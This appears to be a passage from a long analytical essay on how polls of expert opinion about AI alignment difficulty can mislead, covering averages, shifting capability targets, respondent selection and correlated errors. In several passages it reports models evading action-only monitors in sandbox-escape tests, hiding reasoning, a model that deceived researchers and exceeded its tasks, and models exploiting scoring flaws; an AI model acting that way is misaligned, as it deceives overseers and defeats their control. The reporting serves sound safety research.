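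Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This supports Leike's plan, because a weaker model brought a stronger one close to the released version's score. But the score came from audits for the same ten known failures, so the result should persuade Hubinger much less.

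### When the average hides a split

Suppose a poll asks whether alignment is easy (1), moderate (2) or hard (3), and results like these come out between two waves:

| | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Second wave | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 | 2 |

If the same people answered both times, at least 40% changed their answer, but the mean and median stayed the same. A report that gave only the average would show no change, even though the moderate majority had split into two opposed camps. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents agree fell from 0.44 to 0.36, but that drop doesn't prove a split, because answers of 40%, 40% and 20% would also give 0.36, with opinion leaning towards "easy" and no split. The pollster has to publish the share who chose each answer.

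Averages of the ten levels are even less reliable, because *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. If two people both answer 5 and two others answer 2 and 7, the first pair has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But the post describes a suspected big jump between levels 5 and 6. If that step counts as three ordinary ones, level 7 becomes 9 and the second pair's average rises to 5.5. So which pair rates alignment as harder on average depends on the size of that step, which nobody has measured.

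Publishing the share of respondents who chose each answer still doesn't reveal a split within one person's views. Someone who thinks today's models are easy to align and superintelligence is hard may choose "moderate" as a compromise. The 60% who chose it in the first wave could all be people like this, with none of them thinking any part of alignment is moderately difficult. A poll therefore needs separate questions about current models, human-level automated researchers and superintelligence, and should report the full distribution of answers to each. Hubinger and Leike would probably give similar answers about current models, so their differences would appear in the answers to the other two questions.

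### Partial progress on graph isomorphism

Mathematicians also make partial progress and disagree about what it means. Respondents to the 2019 P versus NP poll drew opposite conclusions from Babai's algorithm for graph isomorphism, which greatly reduced the number of steps a computer could need in the worst case. In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz reduced that number again in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*.

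The table shows progress for networks with *n* points, with logarithms in base 2 and unstated constants set to 1. The last column gives the exponent for about a billion points, so 900 means 2⁹⁰⁰ steps.

| Best proven method | Steps | Exponent for 2³⁰ points |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 2^√(*n* log *n*) | about 179,000 |
| Babai's algorithm, as corrected | 2^((log *n*)³) | 27,000 |
| November 2026 | 2^((log *n*)²) | 900 |
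| An example of the goal | *n*³ = 2^(3 log *n*) | 90 |

Theorists agree that each method improves on the one before and on what would put the problem in P, but they disagree about whether anyone can achieve that. The exponent also measures only worst-case progress. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) notes that software had long made the problem easy in practice, so Babai's result mattered far more to theorists than to people who needed to compare networks.

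A yes-or-no question can miss graded beliefs even about a problem like this. According to Gasarch's article in Hemaspaandra's column, two respondents to the 2012 poll said that graph isomorphism would take *n*^(*O*(log *n*)) steps, and Gasarch counted both answers as "not in P". Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz reached that running time 14 years later, although they did not rule out a faster method.

Mathematicians can also prove a whole conjecture without knowing how much it contributes to a larger goal. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this conjecture concerns calculations built from addition and multiplication, and that theorists have seen it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP will still be a theorem even if nobody ever completes the remaining steps to a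 proof of P ≠ NP.

Mathematics, like alignment, therefore has graded results. But mathematicians have a way to expose false progress early, which alignment researchers mostly lack. Babai had to correct a step in his first analysis before the claimed running time held. Another researcher, Du, later claimed the running time that Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz have now proved. They also describe an infinite family of networks on which a test in Du's algorithm fails, and anyone can check those networks today. Researchers have no such example to check if an alignment method fails only on systems more capable than any that exist.

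## Why the target moves as AI systems become more capable

Each time more capable AI systems arrive, "aligning AI" means aligning something new. Pollsters can ask the same question for years while the systems it refers to change, which can't happen with P versus NP, whose meaning is fixed. The changing systems make it hard to interpret even ESPAI's series of answers about how difficult alignment is, the longest available.

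### Seven years of one question

ESPAI respondents first read Stuart Russell's argument that a system with an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values. They then answer the question "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of 1,274 people:

| Answer in 2023 | Share |
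|---|---|
| Much harder | 21% |
| Harder | 36% |
| As hard | 30% |
| Easier | 10% |
| Much easier | 3% |

Grace and colleagues report that the answers in 2022 followed the same pattern, and that respondents in both years rated the problem as harder than respondents had in 2016. They also took it more seriously. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), two thirds of respondents thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, and a third thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in AI. By 2023 these shares had risen to 86% and 70%.

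AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said the results were "coming soon". They do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the public series ends in October 2023.

Respondents compared the difficulty of alignment with that of other problems in AI, so the rise since 2016 may reflect changes in those problems as well as a growing view that alignment is hard. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to write a good high-school essay within 7 years, write simple Python programs within 10, and routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 50. By the 2023 wave, AI could write the essays and the programs but could not yet prove such theorems.

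Solving other problems in AI can push the answer to whether alignment is harder or easier than them in either direction. Suppose four other problems have difficulties of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on some scale, and alignment stays at 6, one more than their average. Researchers then solve the two easiest. Someone who compares alignment only with the remaining problems now faces an average of 7 and switches from "harder" to "easier". Someone else still counts the solved problems, but has learned that they were easier than anyone thought, with a difficulty of 1 each. The average falls to 4, so this person has more reason than before to answer "harder".

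Respondents in later waves predicted later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that ESPAI had asked about in 2016, so they had not simply come to see everything else as easy. Between 2022 and 2023, predictions moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks, yet the pattern of answers about difficulty stayed the same. These figures don't show whether the other problems came to look easier or harder overall, so the rise since 2016 in alignment's difficulty relative to them is only weak evidence that alignment itself came to look harder.

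Russell's text also refers to "highly advanced AI" without specifying how advanced. A respondent in 2016, the year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion Go player, may have imagined a machine that maximises a score regardless of the consequences, while one in 2023 may have imagined a better chatbot.

### Stronger systems that are harder to monitor

Even if alignment research makes no progress between survey waves, AI systems can change, and so can how much people rely on them and how soon they expect much more powerful ones.

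AI systems are changing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

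Even specialists struggle to keep track of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. The March estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left hard enough to separate the strongest models.

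AI systems' abilities have not grown evenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore become much better at long programming tasks, including ones that could do damage, without becoming much better at the judgment that alignment research requires.

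Greater ability can also weaken safeguards that used to work. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. The monitor, often another language model, reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In tests of new models before release, many properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

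These tests mostly measured what models can do when instructed, so they don't show that models would try to escape without being told to. But a developer who used the same monitor on each new generation of models would get less protection each time. Researchers would have to keep improving the monitor just to maintain the same level of safety.

How much these results should change an expert's estimate of alignment's difficulty depends on what that expert expected. AISI had warned in May that oversight was likely to erode. An expert who agreed has learned only that parts of this happened sooner, and might barely change their estimate. One who had counted on models continuing to show their reasoning has learned that the problem is harder than they thought, and might raise their estimate considerably.

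### More uses and higher stakes

Alignment can improve while the number of failures grows. Suppose AI agents take 1 million actions a month and 1 in 1,000 goes against what the user intended, which makes 1,000 failures. Better training then reduces the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, but use grows to 100 million actions a month, so there are now 10,000 failures. To keep the total at 1,000, developers would have had to reduce the rate to 1 in 100,000.

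One expert could look at the rate and say that alignment is improving, while another looks at the total and says that it is getting worse. The harm from each failure matters as well. If *r* is the failure rate, *N* the number of actions and *h* the average harm per failure, the expected harm is

*H* = *r* × *N* × *h*.

If use doubles every six months and the harm per failure doubles every year, their product doubles every four months. Developers would then have to halve the failure rate every four months to keep the total harm constant.

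The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar argument in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026). He thinks that by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications, models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable. But he does not think alignment is improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. Models are still sometimes dishonest, and they still exploit flaws in how people score them and give in to users who try to trick them. They are also far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. Barak adds that researchers must now align vast numbers of agents, whereas they have traditionally studied one model in one conversation.

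The graphs are "fake" because Barak drew them from intuition, so they express his judgment about two rates of improvement without measuring either. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers some support for that judgment. It reports that capabilities have advanced faster than several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. However, practices can fall behind because companies are slow to adopt them, even if the technical problem is not especially hard.

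Barak's most encouraging observation was that alignment kept improving after models had become too capable for people to supervise reliably. He connects this to models showing little sign of scheming or colluding with one another, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. AISI's later results mean that these monitors would offer less protection if models began to scheme. The results don't contradict Barak, because a model that can evade a monitor may still not try.

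The level of safety required also depends on the stakes. According to Transformer, Russell has said that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. An expert who applies that standard to superintelligence could see today's models become ten times safer and still answer that almost all the work remains.

### Less time to solve it

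Some polls ask whether researchers will solve alignment before much more powerful AI arrives. New evidence about when that AI will arrive can change the answer. In the 2022 ESPAI, the combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey the date was 2047, so the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24.

Suppose an expert treats these dates as deadlines and thinks, in both years, that researchers have a 4% chance of solving alignment in any given year. The chance of solving it in time is

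2022: 1 − 0.96³⁸ ≈ 79%
2023: 1 − 0.96²⁴ ≈ 62%.

The expert has only changed their mind about how quickly AI will advance, but appears to have become much more pessimistic about alignment. To keep the answer at 79%, the annual chance would have had to rise from 4% to about 6.3%. A poll could therefore show no change even if alignment research had become over 50% more productive.

ESPAI's difficulty question seems to avoid this problem. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years closer but the difficulty answers barely changed, which suggests that most respondents did not take "hard" to mean "unlikely to be solved in time".

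Expectations moved again in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and it led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. Davidson (2026), one of those readers, writes in *Updates from METR report* that he shifted strongly towards expecting AI to fully automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Both beliefs could lower someone's estimate of the chance of solving alignment in time, though neither is about how hard alignment is.

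Faster AI could also raise that estimate if AI speeds up alignment research. In the example above, doubling the speed of alignment research would fit 48 years of work at the old pace into the 24 years available. The chance of success would be 1 − 0.96⁴⁸, or about 86%, higher than with the later deadline. Barak expects AI to help with alignment research but doesn't think it will be a "magic bullet". He points out that companies will keep deploying AI at higher stakes while they wait for it to solve the problem.

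### Hope in January and fear in November

Several experts publicly revised their views in 2026, and other events could have led poll respondents to revise theirs. Some of these changes came from evidence about alignment, and others came from new systems.

In January, David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, seemingly mostly in response to evidence. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he had expected. His lower estimate also assumed no further progress on alignment, so optimism about future research doesn't explain the cut.

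But the kind of AI people were trying to align had also changed. When Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun debated in 2019 whether AI would ever understand human values, the leading approach was to have systems learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. Today's models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that they come to understand human values "fairly innately". So part of the good news may be that developers switched to a kind of AI that is easier to align. If they rely more on trial and error again, as Hubinger fears they will, some of the old difficulty could return.

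This switch indicates which kind of advanced AI companies will build, so it is evidence for someone asked how hard it will be to align advanced AI of any kind, but not for someone asked about systems that learn only by trial and error.

Garriga-Alonso's optimism also depends on how AI develops. He thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He argues that a new model won't suddenly overpower everyone, because progress has been smooth and each new model requires a lot of capital. A sudden jump in capabilities would undermine this argument even if nobody had learned anything new about alignment methods. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, commented more directly on the methods. He told Transformer that basic techniques for overseeing stronger systems had worked better than he expected, but that he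 expects "lots of stuff" to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It was also supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The cancellation could mean that the new model was less aligned than its predecessor, or that a model that works alone has to be more trustworthy. Outsiders can't tell which without comparable failure rates for both models. They could also see the episode as a success for testing, because OpenAI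 found the problem before release.

In November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed it was safe to release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

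These fears are largely about new systems. An employee could be afraid of an unreleased model in November and still agree with Dalrymple about the models he judged in January. But if methods that worked on weaker models had stopped working on stronger ones, that would be evidence about the problem itself and would support pessimists who had predicted this. To judge this, outsiders would need to know which methods failed and how often. The two reports also describe different people, so they don't show that January's optimists had become afraid by November.

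### When "hard" comes to mean something else

After a year like this, experts may also use words such as "hard" and "safe" differently. Health researchers call this response shift, and have studied it for decades because it affects how patients rate their own health. Someone might rate a backache 7 out of 10 for pain, go through a much more painful operation, and afterwards rate the same backache a 4.

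In a 1999 paper on quality of life, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz called this recalibration. They used "response shift" more broadly, to include two other changes. Patients may reprioritise, for example by giving family more weight than work when they judge how well they are doing. They may also reconceptualise, which means changing their idea of a good quality of life.

All of these can happen to alignment experts. An expert who thought a chatbot's lies were serious misalignment in 2023 may think them minor after reading about a model that tried to break into its testers' infrastructure. Another may start to weigh deception more heavily than offensive answers. A third, persuaded by Barak, may decide that "alignment" includes the collective behavior of thousands of agents. The first expert has only recalibrated the scale, while the other two have changed what they are rating.

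Health researchers sometimes look for recalibration with a "then-test", which asks patients after treatment to rate their earlier condition again. Suppose a patient rates their fatigue 5 out of 10 both before and after treatment, where 10 is the worst. On the then-test, the patient rates their fatigue before treatment as a 3. The original ratings showed no change, but by the patient's present standards, the fatigue has worsened by 2 points.

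A pollster could similarly ask experts in 2026 to rate how hard alignment was in 2023, and compare the answers with what the same people said at the time. The weakness of this method is that, unlike anchor questions, it relies on memory. Patients may misremember how tired they were, and experts may call the 2023 problem easy because they now know which of that year's fears came true.

### What it costs to name a capability level

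A pollster can keep the target fixed by specifying how capable the system is. For example, the question could describe an AI that completes half of all software tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, and ask how likely it is that developers could make that AI reliably do what they intend. If the average answer rose from 40% to 60% between survey waves, a stronger model could not explain the change. The question could also fix the number of uses, the kinds of tasks and the time available for research.

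Capability is hard to specify. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no unit of AI capability always represents the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same rise in temperature. Time horizons have the same problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A poll that asked about horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 hours could not treat them as evenly spaced.

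Systems with the same time horizon can also differ in ways that matter for alignment. One may write out its reasoning while another solves the same tasks without doing so, and a respondent who imagines the first would probably judge the system easier to oversee. The pollster can specify these details, but each one makes the description less likely to match what developers eventually build.

Even a careful description doesn't ensure that respondents imagine the same thing. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the dates should have been similar. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The occupation question came after several questions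 about particular jobs, which may explain part of the 69-year gap.

A poll question that names a capability level also goes out of date. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, those of public models will grow from 27 hours to 100 in about seven months. The next wave of an annual poll would then be about a capability that already exists. The pollster could compare earlier answers with how such models behave, but the question would no longer cover the systems that worry people most.

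The pollster could therefore ask in each wave about both the fixed level and the strongest systems at the time. Suppose the same experts answer in both waves and use the scale in the same way. If their average for the fixed level rises from 40% to 60% while their average for the strongest systems stays at 40%, they think alignment research has progressed but that the systems have become harder to align at about the same pace.

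## How the respondents overlap with the advocates

Different people usually answer each wave of a poll, so readers need to know how the respondents came to count as experts. Many of the people who study alignment most closely chose that career because they think the problem is hard or dangerous.

### How people come to count as experts

Concern draws people into alignment research, since a computer scientist who thinks alignment will be easy has little reason to spend a career on it. Surveys can then select for concern again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 specialists to rate AI risks, warns that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

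Polls of alignment researchers can miss people whose views led them to leave the field. A researcher who decides that alignment is hopeless may leave to campaign for a ban on superintelligence, which removes one of the most pessimistic views from the poll. People who decide that the problem is nearly solved also leave, as Garriga-Alonso did, which removes some of the most optimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes similarly opposing influences on AI researchers in general. Knowing the technical difficulties could raise their estimates of the danger, but people who chose a career in building AI may be inclined to give lower ones.

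Respondents' employers also have an interest in the answers. An AI company benefits if customers and regulators believe that it can make its models safe. A nonprofit that raises money for alignment research benefits if donors think the work is necessary and feasible, so a poll that found alignment easy or impossible could make fundraising harder. These interests can affect a poll even if every respondent is honest, because organisations can hire people who already agree with them.

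We can't determine from theory alone which effect is strongest. Suppose 300 people have studied alignment and rate its difficulty from 0 to 100. A hundred say 20, a hundred say 50 and a hundred say 95, so the average is 55. Ten of those who say 20 and fifty of those who say 50 work in the field. If twenty of those who say 95 also work in it, the field's average is 57.5, slightly more pessimistic than the average for all 300. If only five do, because the others have given up, the field's average is 48.8, which is more optimistic.

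Disbelief can also stop people from answering. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would reach human-level ability. One conference speaker refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to answer. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected such machines later than respondents did. But the other 25 didn't reply, and they probably included anyone who shared the speaker's opinion of the survey.

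### How far selection could distort ESPAI

ESPAI avoids many of these problems because its respondents aren't chosen for expertise in alignment. In 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those whose addresses worked. The invitations offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so recipients had little reason to accept or refuse because of their views on risk.

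To check whether respondents were unusual, the organisers looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average recipient. Neither gap seems to have affected the results much, since respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, and senior researchers answered much like everyone else. People in Asia also answered less often. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so the lower response rate in Asia probably made the results slightly too optimistic.

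Public information doesn't show who refused because of their opinions. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested they might be about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. Even that many refusals would not change the median. Ten percent of non-respondents is about 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone invited. Among respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If all 1,570 would have answered zero and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall to about 53%. That is still a majority, so the median would still be at least 5%.

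Researchers with a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines don't account for the 5% median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome. Only 10.3% of respondents reported such an interest, and respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample.

But a median that selection can hardly move may also fail to reflect progress. Since 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% and the median was exactly 5%, at least 7.8% must have answered exactly 5%. Answers above and below 5% can therefore change a good deal without moving the median. This helps explain why only the mean fell between 2022 and 2023.

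### Polls of people closer to the subject

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, and its members tend to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and gives safety research a higher priority. If a poll averaged the two groups, the result would depend heavily on how many people from each had answered.

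A third of Field's experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, so we could learn little about the research from their views on the problem's difficulty. Safety researchers knew much more and were far more worried. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. However, Field gives nine averages for safety researchers, all multiples of one seventh, so the survey probably included only seven of them. Most had also been through the same fellowship in Cambridge, which supported the survey.

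Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, almost all reached through a post on the forum LessWrong. These researchers generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem. They know the research well, but their answer could also result from who joins the field, since people who think it is on track have less reason to join. The pollsters also had a stake in the result, because they work at AE Studio, a company interested in neglected approaches to alignment. They took the result as support for pursuing such approaches.

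In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk polled attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. ESPAI respondents had given 5% to a similar question about the next 100 years. The surveys were more than two years apart, so part of the gap may reflect events in between, but a summit on existential risk is bound to attract people who think the risk is large.

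| Population | What its answers can tell us | What they can't tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues (ESPAI) | Whether concern extends beyond safety researchers | Whether alignment methods are improving, since few respondents follow them closely |
| Machine learning experts (Field) | Which beliefs about AI tend to go together | What safety researchers in general think, since so few took part |
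| Alignment researchers (Berg and colleagues) | How people who know the research judge it | What people think who studied the problem and then left |
| Summit attendees | What leaders in the field expect | How hard alignment is, since the question also covers other causes of disaster |

The choice of respondents can reverse a survey's result. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* put the same statements to 14 invited researchers and to anyone who visited an online forum. One statement held that additional work on the risk that AI causes suffering on an enormous scale matters more than additional work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panelists mainly studied animal welfare or digital sentience. The groups also differed on a statement closer to alignment. On the forum, 84%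 agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine their internal workings, while the panel was almost evenly split.

### Does knowledge make people worry?

ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or a similar outcome, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. Similarly, Field found that 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than people, agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the subject.

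Studying the subject may make people worry, or worried people may study it more. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but Grace and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. The link is also sometimes weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. This accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

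An experiment can separate the explanations by giving people information and seeing whether they change their minds. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and the respondents' views barely changed. This is some evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of scepticism, but the texts took under five minutes to read.

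A much longer study had a similar result. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records. They read and argued for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. However, the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, who may be harder to persuade than most.

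The study also suggests that the two groups would react differently to progress on alignment. The worried participants said that news about alignment and alignment research would change their forecasts most, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics' median forecast was also so low that it could fall by at most 0.12 percentage points, so a poll of such people would barely change even if someone solved alignment completely.

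### When newcomers change the average

Suppose a poll asks 100 established researchers and 100 newcomers to rate the difficulty of alignment from 0 to 100. The established researchers average 60 and the newcomers 30, so the overall mean is 45. By the next wave there are 300 newcomers, and both groups' averages are the same as before. The mean is now

(100 × 60 + 300 × 30) / 400 = 37.5.

Alignment appears to have become easier, although nobody changed their mind.

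If the pollster records which group each person belongs to, a formula can separate this composition effect from real changes of opinion. Let *w* be a group's share of the respondents and *m* its average answer. The change in the overall mean *M* is

Δ*M* = Σ *w̄* Δ*m* + Σ *m̄* Δ*w*,

where each sum runs over the groups, Δ is the change between waves, and a bar marks the average of the two waves. The sum containing Δ*m* gives the change within groups, and the sum containing Δ*w* gives the effect of their changing shares. In the example, opinion within the groups contributes nothing. The established researchers' share falls by 0.25 and the newcomers' rises by 0.25, which contributes 60 × (−0.25) + 30 × 0.25 = −7.5.

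The two effects can also point in opposite directions. Suppose everyone in the example becomes more pessimistic, so that the averages rise to 66 and 36. The change within groups is then +6, but the changing shares still contribute −7.5. The overall mean falls from 45 to 43.5, so the poll shows a slight improvement even though both groups have become more worried.

Newcomers can make up much of a young field. Only about 40% of Berg and colleagues' respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so a poll of the field two years earlier would have missed most of the others. A change in the mix of respondents has little effect on a poll's result when the groups have similar opinions. In ESPAI, 48% of people with at least 20 years in their field gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, about ten points below the figure for all respondents. If the share of these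 veterans in the sample rose by 20 percentage points, the overall figure would fall by only about two points.

The groups need careful definitions. If the 100 newcomers from the first wave count as established by the second, the established group's average falls from 60 to 45, and the formula shows a change of opinion even though nobody changed their mind. A pollster can avoid this by grouping people by the year they entered the field, which never changes. Asking the same people every time also works, but after a few years they no longer represent a growing field.

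### When a hundred experts are worth five

Averaging many opinions improves accuracy because individual errors tend to cancel, but errors that come from a shared source don't. Suppose *n* respondents make errors of typical size *σ*, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the average error is

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

For *k* people with independent errors it would be *σ*² / *k*. The *n* respondents are therefore worth

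*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 100 respondents and a correlation of 0.2, *k* = 100 / 20.8, or about 5. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, since *k* can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 5 here. A group of 20 people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.05 is worth about 10, twice as much as the hundred.

Nobody knows *ρ* for alignment, because measuring respondents' errors requires knowing the right answers. It could be high, since many alignment researchers read the same forums, attend the same events and depend on the same funders. If *ρ* were 0.05, ESPAI's 2,778 respondents would be equivalent to only about 20 independent ones. A large sample can measure average opinion very precisely even if that opinion is far from the truth.

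A constant shared error does less harm when a poll tracks change. If everyone overestimates the difficulty by 15 points in both waves, the error cancels when the pollster compares them. A new influence that reaches many respondents between waves does not cancel. For example, if 50 people lower their estimates after reading Leike's essay, the poll records 50 changes of mind, but they may all rest on one person's interpretation of Anthropic's audits.

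Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence that opinions spread this way. Participants in both groups expected to learn a lot about AI risk from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. This is reasonable for each person, but it makes their answers less independent.

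People can also be wrong about what their colleagues believe. Most of Berg and colleagues' respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought other alignment researchers did. Anyone who deferred to this perceived consensus would have come to expect AGI within five years, even though most respondents did not.

### Theorists and fusion companies choose themselves too

Self-selection also occurs in fields other than alignment. Researchers choose to study P versus NP, and Gasarch's respondents were volunteers whose answers to some questions depended heavily on their expertise. People who start fusion companies have usually committed their careers to fusion, and their trade body's survey suggests that this affects the dates they give.

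The older fields have outside tests that can eventually correct a shared error. Many theorists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis before AI refuted it, but anyone can check the refutation with a computer, whatever their stake in the hypothesis. If a fusion company promises power by 2035, a grid operator will measure whether it arrives. Such tests can take a long time to come, though. Theorists have believed P ≠ NP for decades without a proof, so for now polls about it depend on the judgment of a self-selected group, as alignment polls do.

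Alignment researchers have no test of this kind for the systems that worry them most. A catastrophe could prove the pessimists right, but too late to be useful, and a year without one is compatible with both sides' views. One substitute is to check who predicts nearer events well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters predicted events in several fields, including AI. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. But across all 38 questions, accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risk, so we can't use these results to decide whose estimates of the danger to trust. Predicting test scores is also a different skill from judging whether an alignment method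 will work.

### Should pollsters exclude committed researchers?

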